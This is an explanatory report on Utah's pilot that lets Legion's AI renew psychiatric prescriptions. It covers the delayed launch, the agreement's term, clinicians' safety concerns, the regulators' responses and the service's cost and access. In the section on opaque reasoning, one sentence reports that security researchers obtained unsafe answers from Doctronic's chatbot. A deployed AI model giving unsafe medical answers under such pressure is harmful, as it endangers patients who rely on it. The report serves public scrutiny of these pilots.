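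Some press reports said the service had started. A Yahoo Finance item of 2 April, summarized on the job site Simplify, reported that Legion was launching a $20-a-month tool. It also placed the company in Utah, though Legion is based in San Francisco. ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care* (2026), published the next day, said the service "began rolling out this month". On 28 April, Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) correctly reported only that the state had issued Legion a licensing waiver in March.

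Legion will also miss its target of offering the service nationwide in 2026. MacWaters had suggested the service would be in every state "very very quickly", though he wouldn't give Hart a timeline.

### May to November

Legion rarely comes up in Utah's public discussion of its pilots over the following months. During a long discussion of AI at the Utah Medical Board's 21 May meeting, Zach Boyd, who directs OAIP, reviewed the pilots and the changes his office had made to them. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day mention Doctronic but not Legion. Boyd gave the board another overview on 18 June, and the *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day don't mention Legion either. Minutes condense hours of discussion into a few lines, so someone may have mentioned the company without the note-taker recording it.

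OAIP's slides for the board, published by the State of Utah, are slightly better evidence. They include early data from Doctronic and a request for help with about 40 new proposals, but nothing about Legion. One would expect this omission if the service hadn't started, because a pilot without patients would have no early data to show, but it isn't proof.

By autumn, officials and reporters were again describing Legion alongside companies whose pilots had made more visible progress. On 9 October Bruce included it in an explanation of how Utah's pilots work. In its FAQ, which also covers pilots approved that month, OAIP answers questions about Doctronic, Legion and August AI together, without saying which services are running. On its page about Legion, OAIP writes that patients "can request a refill in minutes" and that the pilot "runs for 12 months", but gives no start date. A patient in Utah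 could easily conclude from that page that the service was open.

OAIP must submit a public report on its agreements and their outcomes to a committee of the state legislature by 30 November each year. The 2026 report should give a more formal account of Legion's status.

### Why the delay?

Neither Legion nor OAIP has publicly explained it. There are some plausible reasons, but they are guesses.

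One possible reason for the delay is that Legion had a lot to arrange. According to OAIP's FAQ, a company must have malpractice insurance for mistakes its AI initiates, or insure itself, "before enrolling a single patient". Insurers have little experience of such mistakes, so a policy may have taken a long time to negotiate. Legion also needed Utah-licensed clinicians to take escalated cases, and by mid-2026 it was advertising for nurse practitioners in the state.

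The basic software is a less likely cause of the delay. Under OAIP's current published procedure, a company gives the office a demonstration or test version before anyone signs. If Legion followed the same steps, OAIP had seen a working product by March. The product may still have needed months of further testing, and if Legion spent the time on that, the delay was probably good for patients.

The dispute over Doctronic may also have delayed Legion. On 20 April, in the month when Legion was supposed to start, most of the medical licensing board signed a letter asking Utah to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The same reasoning would have covered Legion's first 250 requests, so the letter alone gave the state little reason to hold Legion back. But the state then set stricter health record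 requirements and clearer liability terms for Doctronic's pilot, and it may have asked Legion to make similar changes before opening.

### When does the agreement run out?

The delay probably uses up part of Legion's 12 months. The Utah Code limits how long the regulatory relief is in effect, and that period can begin before a company has any patients. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs for 12 months from signing. If Legion's agreement has the same clause, it expires in mid-March 2027, 12 months after the signing date TechRepublic reported. By the end of December, nine and a half of those months would have passed without Legion treating anyone under the agreement.

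Legion could have more time if the parties chose a later start date for the agreement. OAIP's public descriptions of the agreement, including its fact sheet, give the length of the term but not the start date. If the parties tied the start date to the launch, the pilot could run through most of 2027.

There is no public sign that they did, or that they have since amended or restarted the agreement. The changes to refill contracts listed in OAIP's FAQ all concern Doctronic: a new rule for moving to the second phase and the removal of two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. The statute doesn't provide for pausing the time limit while a company gets ready.

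### Seventeen requests a day

This table shows how many requests a day Legion would need to finish the first 250 reviews, and all 1,250, by 15 March 2027, assuming the agreement ends then. The April date is a proxy for the original plan.

| Launch date | Days left | Requests a day to reach 250 | Requests a day to reach 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2026 | 334 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 15 December 2026 | 90 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
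| 31 December 2026 | 74 | 3.4 | 16.9 |
| 31 January 2027 | 43 | 5.8 | 29.1 |

Reviewing 17 requests a day wouldn't be hard. At five minutes each, they would take one clinician under an hour and a half.

Finding the patients would be harder. Doctronic's AI may authorize up to 90 days of a drug at a time. If Legion's does the same, hardly anyone who signs up in January will need the same drug again before mid-March, so Legion would need about 1,250 subscribers, or somewhat fewer if many of them take two drugs. Its Texas clinic had been open for well over a year when the company reported about 2,000 patients there. With 30-day supplies, a person who joined on the first day could make three requests, so about 420 subscribers would be enough if they all joined that day. Legion's waitlist might supply many early users, but the company hasn't published how many people are on it.

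Doctronic's experience suggests a slower pace. It started in January 2026 and was still in its first phase in May, at least three months later, whereas Legion would have about two and a half months for all its phases. The comparison is rough, because Doctronic may have reached 250 cases earlier and been waiting for OAIP's permission to move on. But if Legion is no faster, its agreement will expire while a clinician is still checking every request, before the AI has renewed any prescription on its own authority.

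Even at 17 requests a day, Legion could lose time between phases. It would have its first 250 cases after about 15 days. If OAIP then took two weeks to examine them, and requests that arrived during that time didn't count toward the next 1,000, Legion would need about 22 requests a day over the remaining time.

Utah's new rule for Doctronic would slow Legion's progress further if the state applied it to Legion. Doctronic now has to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. Legion's drugs might form three groups: the SSRIs, the drugs that also act on noradrenaline, and the rest. The first phase would take 750 requests, or about ten a day from the end of December. Pennic's December article still describes a single set of 250, so the state probably hasn't applied the rule to Legion.

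Legion doesn't have to finish the reviews before the agreement expires. OAIP writes that its pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a company that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage. This policy is right for patients, but it also means that a pilot launched in late December probably won't reach the later phases, where the AI acts before a clinician's review, unless Utah gives Legion more time.

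### Could Utah extend it?

With both extensions the statute allows, the pilot could run until March 2029. Legion would have to request an extension at least 30 days before the current term ends, by about 13 February 2027, and OAIP would have to decide before the term expired. Extensions aren't automatic, as OAIP's FAQ notes about Doctronic, whose first year ended in October 2026. The FAQ doesn't state whether Doctronic received one.

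OAIP wants the request included in an annual report due by the end of the agreement's eleventh month. The report is supposed to cover safety, progress through the phases, and any measured benefits to public health, such as patients taking their medication more reliably or making fewer emergency visits. If Legion opens on 31 December, it will have about 44 days of experience to report, or roughly 130 cases at three requests a day. Few of those patients will have come back for a second renewal, so the report could contain almost nothing about whether they stayed on their medication.

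OAIP would then mainly have to judge whether the experiment is still worth running. An extension seems fairly likely, because the state makes these agreements to gather evidence and would have very little from this one. But the office might reasonably ask why there were no patients in the first nine months, and Legion's answer could matter more than its first 130 cases.

The public may have even less information. OAIP expects companies to publish a quarterly report giving the current phase, the dates of any moves between phases, and how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. If the quarters run from the launch, Legion's first public report would be due around the end of March, about two weeks after the agreement's likely expiry. Utah's legislature normally meets from January to early March, so lawmakers would probably have to consider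 the draft bill on clinical AI without that report.

If Utah refused an extension, the ordinary licensing rules would apply to Legion's AI again. Dana, the invented sertraline patient, might get a 90-day renewal from it on 4 January and need the next one in early April. By then the AI couldn't authorize it, so she would have to go to a Legion clinician or back to her family doctor. A patient who subscribes this winter has reason to ask Legion who will handle the next renewal if the pilot ends, and whether it will cost extra.

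## What do doctors fear could go wrong, and how are they answered?

Doctors' main fear is that the AI will renew a drug for someone whose condition has changed. Two psychiatrists, Brent Kious of the University of Utah and John Torous of Harvard Medical School, discussed Legion's plan with Hart in April 2026. Kious thought the service "could be safe in principle", depending on the details. Torous said he would avoid it for now. Most other critics have written about Doctronic, because it already had patients in Utah and Legion didn't, but much of what they say applies to Legion too.

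### Patients who hide symptoms or don't notice them

Kious said that the chatbot might not ask the right question, and that a patient might not recognize a side effect or might answer inaccurately. Some patients may give whatever answers get them their tablets fastest. He acknowledged that patients mislead psychiatrists too, and that much of psychiatry relies on what patients report. But in person he also notices how they present themselves and what they avoid saying. If a patient looks exhausted and pauses for a long time before saying "fine", the psychiatrist gets a warning that the typed word wouldn't give.

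He also suspected that a chatbot would make it easier for patients to change their answers until they got the result they wanted. Legion could limit this by saving every attempt and escalating any patient who reports suicidal thoughts in one attempt and denies them in the next. The agreement already requires escalation for conflicting answers, though it isn't clear whether that includes answers from separate attempts.

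MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that all remote care carries some risk, with or without AI. That's true, but the risks differ. Legion's clinicians in Texas see their patients on video. The AI compares less favorably with a video visit than with a busy doctor who approves a renewal without contacting the patient.

The last question on the PHQ-9, a short depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks the person has thought about being better off dead or about hurting themselves. In 2013, Gregory Simon and colleagues reported on 84,418 outpatients who had filled it in. Within a year, about 4% of those who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide, compared with 0.4% of those who answered "not at all", a tenfold difference that makes the question worth asking.

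A "no" is much less informative. Suppose that 10,000 patients answer the question and 9,500 choose "not at all". At Simon's rate, 38 of those 9,500 would attempt suicide within a year. Even if the other 500 all had the highest rate, they would account for only 20 attempts. Samantha Louzon and colleagues also found in 2016 that about 70% of US Veterans Health Administration patients who died by suicide had answered "not at all". Some had probably hidden suicidal thoughts. Others may not have had any when they answered, in which case a psychiatrist might have missed the danger too.

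Mania is difficult in a different way, because people who are becoming manic often feel wonderful and see nothing to report. In 2000, Robert Hirschfeld and colleagues tested a one-page form, the Mood Disorder Questionnaire, on 198 patients. It identified 73% of those with bipolar disorder and correctly ruled out 90% of those without it. Legion could use such a form at sign-up to find people who should see a clinician first, but it would still miss about a quarter of those with bipolar disorder. Because its questions cover a person's whole life, it also couldn't show whether Marcus, the invented patient sleeping three hours a night, is manic this week.

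A language model might do better than a form because it can ask a follow-up question, but there is less evidence for this. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they didn't distinguish well between the intermediate levels of risk. The study tested how cautiously chatbots answer, not whether they can recognize a suicidal patient, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. A more relevant study would have the AI and a clinician interview the same patients separately on the same day, then follow the patients for several months.

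### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said at the May meeting that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it has, and that patients may leave out part of their history, deliberately or by accident, according to the board's minutes. One protection is to check patients' answers against their medical records.

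In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's electronic health record before renewing a drug. Doctronic already checks dispensing records, but those don't show a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for a patient on an SSRI.

Suppose a psychiatrist had diagnosed Marcus with bipolar disorder last month and advised him to come off escitalopram, but Marcus, who felt terrific, had ignored the advice. He would still look like an ideal patient in his dispensing record, which would show eight months of escitalopram collected on time. A new prescription for lithium might give the AI a clue, but only if he had collected it. The diagnosis and the advice would be in the psychiatrist's notes. Some people with bipolar disorder do take an antidepressant alongside a mood stabilizer, so the diagnosis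 alone wouldn't rule out a renewal, but a clinician ought to know about it before renewing the drug.

OAIP set out three options for Doctronic:

| Option | What it would require | Main drawback, according to OAIP |
|---|---|---|
| A | The AI may renew only if Doctronic can retrieve the patient's EHR, or if the patient accepts a free remote appointment | Some patients would lose access |
| B | Doctronic recommends retrieving the EHR or having the free appointment, and records the reason if the patient declines | OAIP lists none |
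| C | No new requirement | The AI would still lack information, and the state would learn nothing about what stops patients sharing records |

OAIP recommended B. Its main objection to A was that many people have no regular doctor whose records Doctronic could retrieve. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor, and national estimates from 9.7% to about 25%. It also argued that records would improve safety only modestly, because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which recent test results matter most and a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase.

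The concern about access applies to Legion as well, but the safety argument is weaker for psychiatric drugs. Excluding lithium removes a drug that needs blood tests, but it doesn't address the risk to a patient on sertraline who has a new bipolar diagnosis or a recent hospital stay. OAIP itself listed mood stability among the things that neither a dispensing record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures. If the AI passes its first concordance test, a clinician will check only the first 250 of Legion's requests in advance.

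So something closer to option A would make sense for Legion. A patient without accessible records could have one appointment with a clinician before the first AI renewal. On the salaries Legion advertises, half an hour of a nurse practitioner's time costs roughly $30 to $60, or two to three months of a $19 subscription. That's a significant cost for a cheap service, but Legion would pay it only once per patient and get a proper psychiatric history in return.

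Utah has tightened the health-record requirements for Doctronic's pilot, according to the state's slides, but OAIP's page on Legion doesn't mention a similar change.

### Staying on a drug for too long

Kious told Hart that automated renewals could add to an "epidemic of over-treatment" in psychiatry, in which people take medication for longer than they need. Torous said that some patients benefit from staying on a drug for years and others would do better on less or none, so someone has to keep reconsidering the treatment.

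Legion's AI is supposed to ask whether the drug is working and escalate if it isn't, which should catch many patients whose drug has failed. The question won't do much for a patient who has been well for two years and might stay well without the drug. She'll truthfully answer that everything is fine, and neither an AI nor a psychiatrist can tell from that answer whether she still needs the drug. The usual way to find out is to lower the dose slowly and watch what happens, which the AI isn't allowed to do.

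A British trial published in 2021 gives a good idea of how such patients fare. Gemma Lewis and colleagues recruited 478 people from general practices who had taken an antidepressant for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. All took citalopram, fluoxetine, sertraline or mirtazapine, which are also on Legion's list. Half continued, and the other half switched gradually to a placebo without knowing it. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued.

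Both sides can use these numbers. Stopping caused about 17 extra relapses per 100 people, so most doctors would be wary of letting a patient run out by accident. But 44% of those who stopped did not relapse that year, and some of them probably no longer needed the drug.

Legion also has a mild financial reason to keep renewing prescriptions, since a subscriber who comes off medication no longer needs the subscription. The required check-in every six months would be a natural time to ask whether the patient still needs the drug. Legion could tell patients this when they sign up.

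### The harm of running out

The people in Lewis's trial came off their drugs gradually, whereas a patient whose renewal is late stops all at once. Jonathan Henssler and colleagues combined 79 studies in 2024 and found that 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant had at least one new symptom, such as dizziness or nausea, compared with 17% of people who stopped a placebo. The difference suggests that stopping the drug itself caused symptoms in about one person in seven. Roughly 3% of people who stopped an antidepressant had severe symptoms. Venlafaxine and paroxetine, both on Legion's list, were among the drugs with more severe reactions.

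Michail Kalfas and colleagues pooled 50 trials in 2025 and found a smaller average effect. A week after stopping, people who had taken an antidepressant had about one more symptom than people who had taken a placebo. But many of the trials in such reviews lasted only a few months, and people who have taken a drug for years may find it harder to stop.

How a person stops also seems to affect the risk of relapse. In late 2025, Debora Zaccoletti and colleagues compared strategies across 76 trials with more than 17,000 participants. They estimated that slow tapering with psychological support would prevent about one relapse for every five people, compared with stopping abruptly or tapering quickly.

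These studies are reasonable evidence for renewing prescriptions on time, but they don't measure the harm Legion would prevent. Most late renewals cause a gap of days, whereas the trials followed people who stopped altogether. The effect of a gap also depends on the drug. Fluoxetine stays in the body for weeks, so a patient may feel nothing after four missed days, while someone on venlafaxine can feel ill after one or two. To estimate the benefit, Legion would need to know how many days its patients went without medication before and after joining.

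In its May memorandum, OAIP relied on a much broader estimate, which links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. The estimate covers all kinds of drugs, including those for heart disease, and people who forgot their tablets, couldn't afford them or didn't want them. Faster renewals would help only some of these people. OAIP was right that a safety analysis should count the harm from missed medication, but this estimate provides very little information about antidepressants in Utah.

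### Losing a chance to notice a change

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors of internal medicine, argued in a 25 June letter to the medical board about Doctronic that a renewal request can be an important chance to identify a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. Similarly, Smith said in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed.

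Some doctors deliberately write few refills so that a patient they're worried about has to come back, and an AI renewal could let the patient skip that visit. At the board's March meeting, members asked Zach Boyd, OAIP's director, whether physicians could opt out of the Doctronic pilot. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), he said they couldn't, because the service was for consumers and the choice belonged to the patient. Legion will also sell directly to patients, but it could at least ask them whether their prescriber wanted to see them before the next renewal, and escalate if so.

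The main safeguard in Legion's agreement is that patients must check in with a provider after six months or 10 refills. If Legion confirms that these visits take place, nobody should be able to go for years without seeing a clinician. A person with depression can change a lot in six months, but many stable patients see their doctors no more often than that.

How much contact the AI would replace also depends on the doctor. Kious said that most psychiatrists are probably happy to renew an established patient's prescription without an appointment, unless they're worried about the patient or the drug is risky. If that's right, the AI would replace a brief check rather than a visit for many patients. But the doctor doing that check knows the patient and might remember, for instance, that they became manic two years ago. Smith's objection is strongest for patients whose doctors require a visit.

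### Reasoning that outsiders can't inspect

Kious said that AI prescribing "feels a bit like alchemy right now" and asked for more transparency, more science and more rigorous testing before companies offer it to patients. Torous doubted that any current AI could understand the circumstances behind a person's medication plan. Security researchers have obtained unsafe answers from Doctronic's public chatbot, although Axios pointed out that Utah's renewal system has some safeguards of its own.

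Doctors often use treatments they can't fully explain. Psychiatrists don't know exactly why SSRIs work, but they prescribe them because trials have shown that they help. By the same reasoning, a doctor wouldn't need to follow every step inside Legion's AI if good studies had shown that it reliably stopped renewals for the right patients. Neither Legion nor Utah has published such a study. Until one exists, outsiders have to judge the system by its design, most of which Legion has kept private.

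Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, made the same complaint about Doctronic. He told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch, and that officials were mostly taking the company's word. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies that also count missed problems, medication errors and wrongly refused renewals, and check whether some groups of patients fare worse.

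Utah answers that the pilots exist to produce this evidence while a doctor still checks each case. This argument is reasonable for the first phase but less convincing for the later ones.

### The medical board's protest

Eight doctors and three physician assistants signed a letter dated 20 April asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one patients could stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review such plans.

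At the March meeting, Smith had said, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," according to KUER.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in a letter from Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of DOPL. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it started and suggested many changes, a number of which the state adopted. They also said the service was already operating "at the standard of care" because a physician was approving each renewal. They denied any financial interest and reminded the board that its role was advisory. In a footnote, they objected that the board should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting.

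Both letters have gaps. The board members didn't mention that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, which was the state's best argument. They also listed dose adjustment as part of a renewal, though the AI may not change doses. The state didn't say whether the medical professionals it consulted had concluded that the pilot was safe. When KUER asked about this, the department gave no immediate answer. In a separate statement, the department told KUER that the board's concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions" and that the law hadn't required it to consult the board.

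Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, agreed with the board on much of this. He wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot, because a badly designed one could harm patients and still produce data too poor to learn from.

On 21 May the board dealt with the complaint about procedure by voting in a public meeting to ratify the letter. The minutes record a unanimous vote, even though two public members who were present explained why they hadn't signed. William Hamilton, a physician who had signed, said he appreciated the integration of AI but was concerned about how the state had introduced it.

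The board then held a special meeting on AI on 18 June, where James Sutton, a physician assistant, complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". Members also discussed forming a working group with OAIP. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) put an update from an AI working group on the board's September agenda. Meanwhile, Utah kept approving pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more in October.

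### Where the professional bodies stand

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization in the country, opposes letting AI make such decisions alone. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) in January that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. At its annual meeting in June, the AMA adopted policies that call for AI to be an assistive tool and for doctors to keep oversight of patient care (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). Those policies deal mainly with software that advises doctors and with insurers' coverage decisions. A separate AMA resolution, drafted for the same meeting, went further and proposed a model law against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe.

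In letters to Congress in April, the AMA wrote that AI tools designed well and specifically for mental health care could help patients who struggle to get care, but that chatbots lacked safety protocols, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026).

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose model bill would let states license AI medical services, told the Associated Press that resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial stake in who may practice medicine. But if Kious is right that psychiatrists often renew prescriptions for free, they would lose little income to this service. The more autonomous care that Legion wants to offer later would threaten their income more.

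The American Psychiatric Association has taken a softer line than the AMA. In its *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026), updated on 26 March, it describes Utah's experiments without calling for an end to them and accepts that carefully designed pilots can be useful. The association worries that a structured questionnaire can easily miss the small changes in behavior and circumstances that psychiatric prescribing depends on. It asks for human oversight of higher-risk decisions, independent clinical validation before wide use, clearer liability and continuous monitoring. Legion's plan meets some of these requests, since it excludes the riskiest drugs and includes monthly samples, but nobody has announced an independent clinical validation of its AI.

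In its 4 May 2026 statement, *APA Welcomes National Focus on Mental Health, Urges Evidence-Based Approach*, the American Psychiatric Association also supports more research and training on when to stop psychiatric drugs. It notes that many people need their medication, sometimes to stay alive.

Members of the American Psychiatric Association are divided about AI. In a survey reported in the association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), 40% called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional approaches, 38% said AI would make professionals more effective, and 23% were unsure how the risks compared with the benefits. The survey also found that 40% had never used AI in their practice.

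Representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards told the Utah Medical Board in June that the federation had so far written guidance only for AI that assists a clinician. In a July letter published by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 11 organizations asked the federation to oppose AI renewals.

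## Does a $19 subscription widen access to psychiatric care?

The $19 subscription would probably widen access for some people who already take an antidepressant and have lost their prescriber. It can't help anyone waiting for a diagnosis or a first prescription, and most patients who have a doctor could renew more cheaply elsewhere.

### What the subscription includes

Hart reported that in April 2026 Legion was promising Utah patients "fast, simple refills" for $19 a month. He didn't say whether one subscription covers several drugs, whether patients can cancel between renewals, or whether the required check-in with a clinician costs extra. The founders don't give a price in their launch post on Y Combinator's site, and neither do Constantin and Pennic in their December articles. The price could change before the service opens.

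The drug almost certainly costs extra, because Legion would send the renewal to the patient's own pharmacy, which charges for the tablets as usual. Doctronic's service works the same way, and its patient page, *Prescription refills without the wait*, lists the drug as a separate cost. Doctronic doesn't bill insurers for its own fee, though a patient's insurance may cover the drug. Legion's subscription probably follows the same pattern, even though its Texas clinic takes insurance.

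All 13 drugs that TechRepublic names are available as generics, and a three-month supply of a common one often costs less than $20 with a discount card. Three months of the subscription costs $57, so some patients would pay Legion more than they pay the pharmacy.

The $20 price in some reports is probably just $19 rounded up. It appears, for example, in the Yahoo Finance item summarized on Simplify.

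### A year's cost for one patient

Dana, the invented patient on 100 mg of sertraline, needs four 90-day supplies a year. Besides the two AI services and her own doctor, she could use a telehealth company with human clinicians, such as Amazon. Patients can request a prescription renewal on Amazon's *Depression* page, and in August 2025 its one-off telehealth visits started at $29, depending on the state.

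| How Dana renews | Fees for a year, without the drug | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Message to her family doctor | $0 | The practice doesn't charge for renewals or ask for a visit |
| Doctronic | $16 | Four renewals at $4 |
| Insured visits | $60 | Two visits with a $30 copay |
| Amazon telehealth | $116 | Four visits at the lowest advertised price |
| Legion | $228 | Twelve months at $19 |

Even if Dana renewed every 30 days, Doctronic would cost her $48, about a fifth of Legion's price. With 90-day supplies, she would have to take more than 14 drugs before Doctronic's fees exceeded Legion's $228. If Legion lets people subscribe only in the months when they need a renewal, its price falls to $76, still nearly five times what Doctronic would charge for the same renewals.

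The table also leaves out the check-ups that the AI services require. Legion's patients must see a clinician within six months. At that appointment, Dana's doctor could prescribe enough refills to last until the next appointment, which would leave Legion nothing to renew.

Legion has some advantages over Doctronic. It covers trazodone and mirtazapine, which weren't on the list that Doctronic signed, and it specializes in psychiatry. A patient might reasonably pay more for quick access to a psychiatric clinician, if the subscription turns out to include that.

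### The pharmacist's emergency refill

If Dana runs out while her doctor is away, her pharmacist may be able to help without any AI. Under *Utah Code § 58-17b-608*, a pharmacist may refill a prescription in an emergency without the prescriber's authorization if:

- the drug isn't a controlled substance, and the patient is currently using it;
- the prescriber isn't promptly available;
- the refill is in the interest of the patient's health;
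- the same pharmacy hasn't already given an emergency refill on that prescription.

According to FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 58. Occupations and Professions § 58-17b-608. Emergency refills*, a pharmacy with the prescription on file may dispense more than three days' supply as an emergency refill only if the prescription has no refills left or expired within the past 30 days. The limit is then a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, whichever is less. The pharmacist must also tell the prescriber as soon as practicable.

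Dana had nine tablets left and no refills. An emergency refill of 30 would give her 39 days to reach her family doctor, and the doctor would learn that she had run out of refills. She would pay only for the tablets and any pharmacy fee.

This works well for a patient whose doctor is slow to reply, but each pharmacy can do it only once per prescription, and the pharmacist may refuse. A patient with no doctor to go back to will run out again a month later.

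Utah pharmacists can also reduce the number of trips a patient makes. Under *Utah Code § 58-17b-608.1*, they may usually combine a prescription's remaining refills into a supply of up to 100 days. The prescriber can prohibit this, and it doesn't apply to controlled substances.

### Where Utah's shortage figures come from

OAIP wrote in its fact sheet on Legion that most Utah counties have designated shortages of mental health providers, "leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to behavioral healthcare". It expects faster renewals to prevent some patients from getting worse and to free clinicians for more complex cases.

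OAIP cites no source for either figure. Hart, PYMNTS and Gizmodo repeated the 500,000 figure, but they took it from the state, so their articles add no independent support. Hart also strengthened the claim by dropping "up to" and "adequate", writing that shortages had left 500,000 residents "without access to mental health care". On its later page about the pilot, OAIP makes the same argument without the number, and writes only that many parts of Utah don't have enough providers.

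The claim about counties would be easier to check, because the federal government publishes a list of shortage areas. It designates them largely by comparing the number of mental health professionals with the population. Pennic reports that roughly 40% of Americans live in such an area.

Many people who live in areas designated as short of mental health providers do have a prescriber. MacWaters told Hart that the pilot was critical for reaching the hundreds of thousands of Utahns who live in these areas, but only those who already take a drug on the list and meet the other conditions could use it.

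Utah has about 3.5 million people, so the state's upper figure of 500,000 is about one resident in seven. Roughly one in eight American adults takes an antidepressant. If Utah is typical, about 300,000 adults there take one, and many of them might qualify for AI renewals. Legion's potential market is large, but it isn't the same group as the 500,000. Behavioral healthcare also includes therapy and addiction treatment, which a renewal service doesn't provide.

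### Waiting for a first appointment

Brent Kious, the University of Utah psychiatrist, told Hart that the advantages of an AI refill system "may be overstated". He suspected that it wouldn't increase access "for those who are most in need of care", because its patients must already have a treatment plan. Gizmodo's *Utah Is Giving Dr. AI the Power to Renew Drug Prescriptions* acknowledges that the shortage is a serious problem but says it is unclear whether Legion is a solution.

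The waiting times that people quote in Legion's favor mostly support Kious, because an AI that can only continue an existing prescription doesn't shorten those waits. Simplify's summary presents the service as a response to a median wait of 67 days for a psychiatry appointment. A 2023 study by Ching-Fang Sun and colleagues, who contacted psychiatrists in five states, not including Utah, found the same median wait for new patients seeking in-person appointments and a median of 43 days for video appointments. Pennic's national average of nearly seven weeks is for behavioral health services in general.

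OAIP made a similar comparison in its May memorandum on Doctronic, writing that new patients in Utah may wait several weeks or months for an appointment and that an AI could cut the wait to minutes for an eligible renewal. This comparison holds for someone who needs a new doctor just to keep taking the same drug. An established patient doesn't need a new-patient appointment to get a renewal, so the AI would replace a message or a short visit.

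Kious says most psychiatrists renew prescriptions for free without a visit unless the patient or the drug worries them. Hart pointed out that Legion's AI may not handle those exceptions. If Kious is right, psychiatrists ask for an appointment mainly in cases the AI would have to pass to a clinician anyway.

Legion's best reply is that many people don't have such a helpful prescriber. Its founders describe stable patients who have to book and pay for a visit just to continue a drug that works. Family doctors write many antidepressant prescriptions, and their practices have their own rules about visits and fees. Kious was giving his impression of his own profession, and the founders have a service to sell. Neither side has published figures on how often stable patients in Utah get a free renewal, how long it takes, or how many run out of medication first.

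It is also unclear whose patients may join. PYMNTS wrote that they must have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist. TechRepublic's description of the signed agreement mentions only drugs that someone has already prescribed. Requiring a psychiatrist would limit access by excluding many people in the areas with the fewest psychiatrists.

### How much time would clinicians get back?

Suppose that 1,000 patients each make four requests a year, and that a doctor would have spent three minutes on each. Taking over all 4,000 requests would save 200 hours. But if Legion's AI escalated 28% of them, as Doctronic's did in its early results, clinicians would have to handle 1,120 cases. At ten minutes each, that would take 187 hours, nearly all the time saved. (The minutes are invented.)

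Legion may do better than this because its drug list is shorter and its patients have to be stable. But the service will probably use more clinician time than it saves during the first 250 requests, because a clinician has to check every one.

A family doctor with five patients on Legion's service would save about an hour a year, three minutes at a time. That might make a busy day slightly easier, but it wouldn't open a slot for a new psychiatric patient.

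The AI would save clinicians much more time if it replaced appointments. If each of the 1,000 patients avoided one half-hour visit a year, clinicians would get back 500 hours in blocks long enough to see other patients. Whether that happens depends on how many patients now make appointments only to renew a prescription, which is the main point Kious and Legion disagree on.

### Who could gain

The case that Legion widens access is strongest for **people between prescribers**. Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and takes mirtazapine. Her family doctor has closed his practice, she has run out of refills, and her new doctor can't see her for 67 days. An emergency refill would cover at most 30 of those days, leaving her without medication for at least 37. If Legion's AI could authorize a 90-day supply, she would have enough tablets to last until the appointment. She would pay $19 to $57, depending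 on how long she had to subscribe. Legion would not be her only option, since a human telehealth clinician might do the same for about $29.

Many people may be in Ruth's position. OAIP's memorandum included an estimate that more than a fifth of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, but some of them have a psychiatrist, and many take no psychiatric drug.

OAIP expects **rural patients** to benefit because they could avoid a long drive if their doctor requires an in-person visit before each renewal. A video visit saves the same drive, but unlike the AI, it requires an appointment. Patients without a good phone signal or a nearby pharmacy would gain little from either.

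Uninsured patients often pay the full price of a visit, which can easily exceed $100. Legion would be much cheaper for someone who would otherwise need four such visits a year, although they would also have to pay for Legion's required check-ins unless the subscription includes them. Doctronic would be cheaper still if it covers the drug.

Some people might also benefit from how the service works. OAIP's update on Doctronic after about three months mentions anecdotal reports that people liked its round-the-clock availability, immediate answers and support for several languages. These features could matter more than a lower price to a patient who works during clinic hours or struggles to explain side effects in English.

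### What data would show it

Every figure in Legion's monthly reports to the state could look excellent while the service reached only people who already had a doctor willing to renew their prescription for free. OAIP plans to track how quickly Doctronic's patients get their medication and how reliably they take it. Similar measures would be useful for Legion, along with a few questions at sign-up:

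- Do you have a prescriber now, and have you asked them for this renewal?
- How long would you have to wait, and what would it cost?
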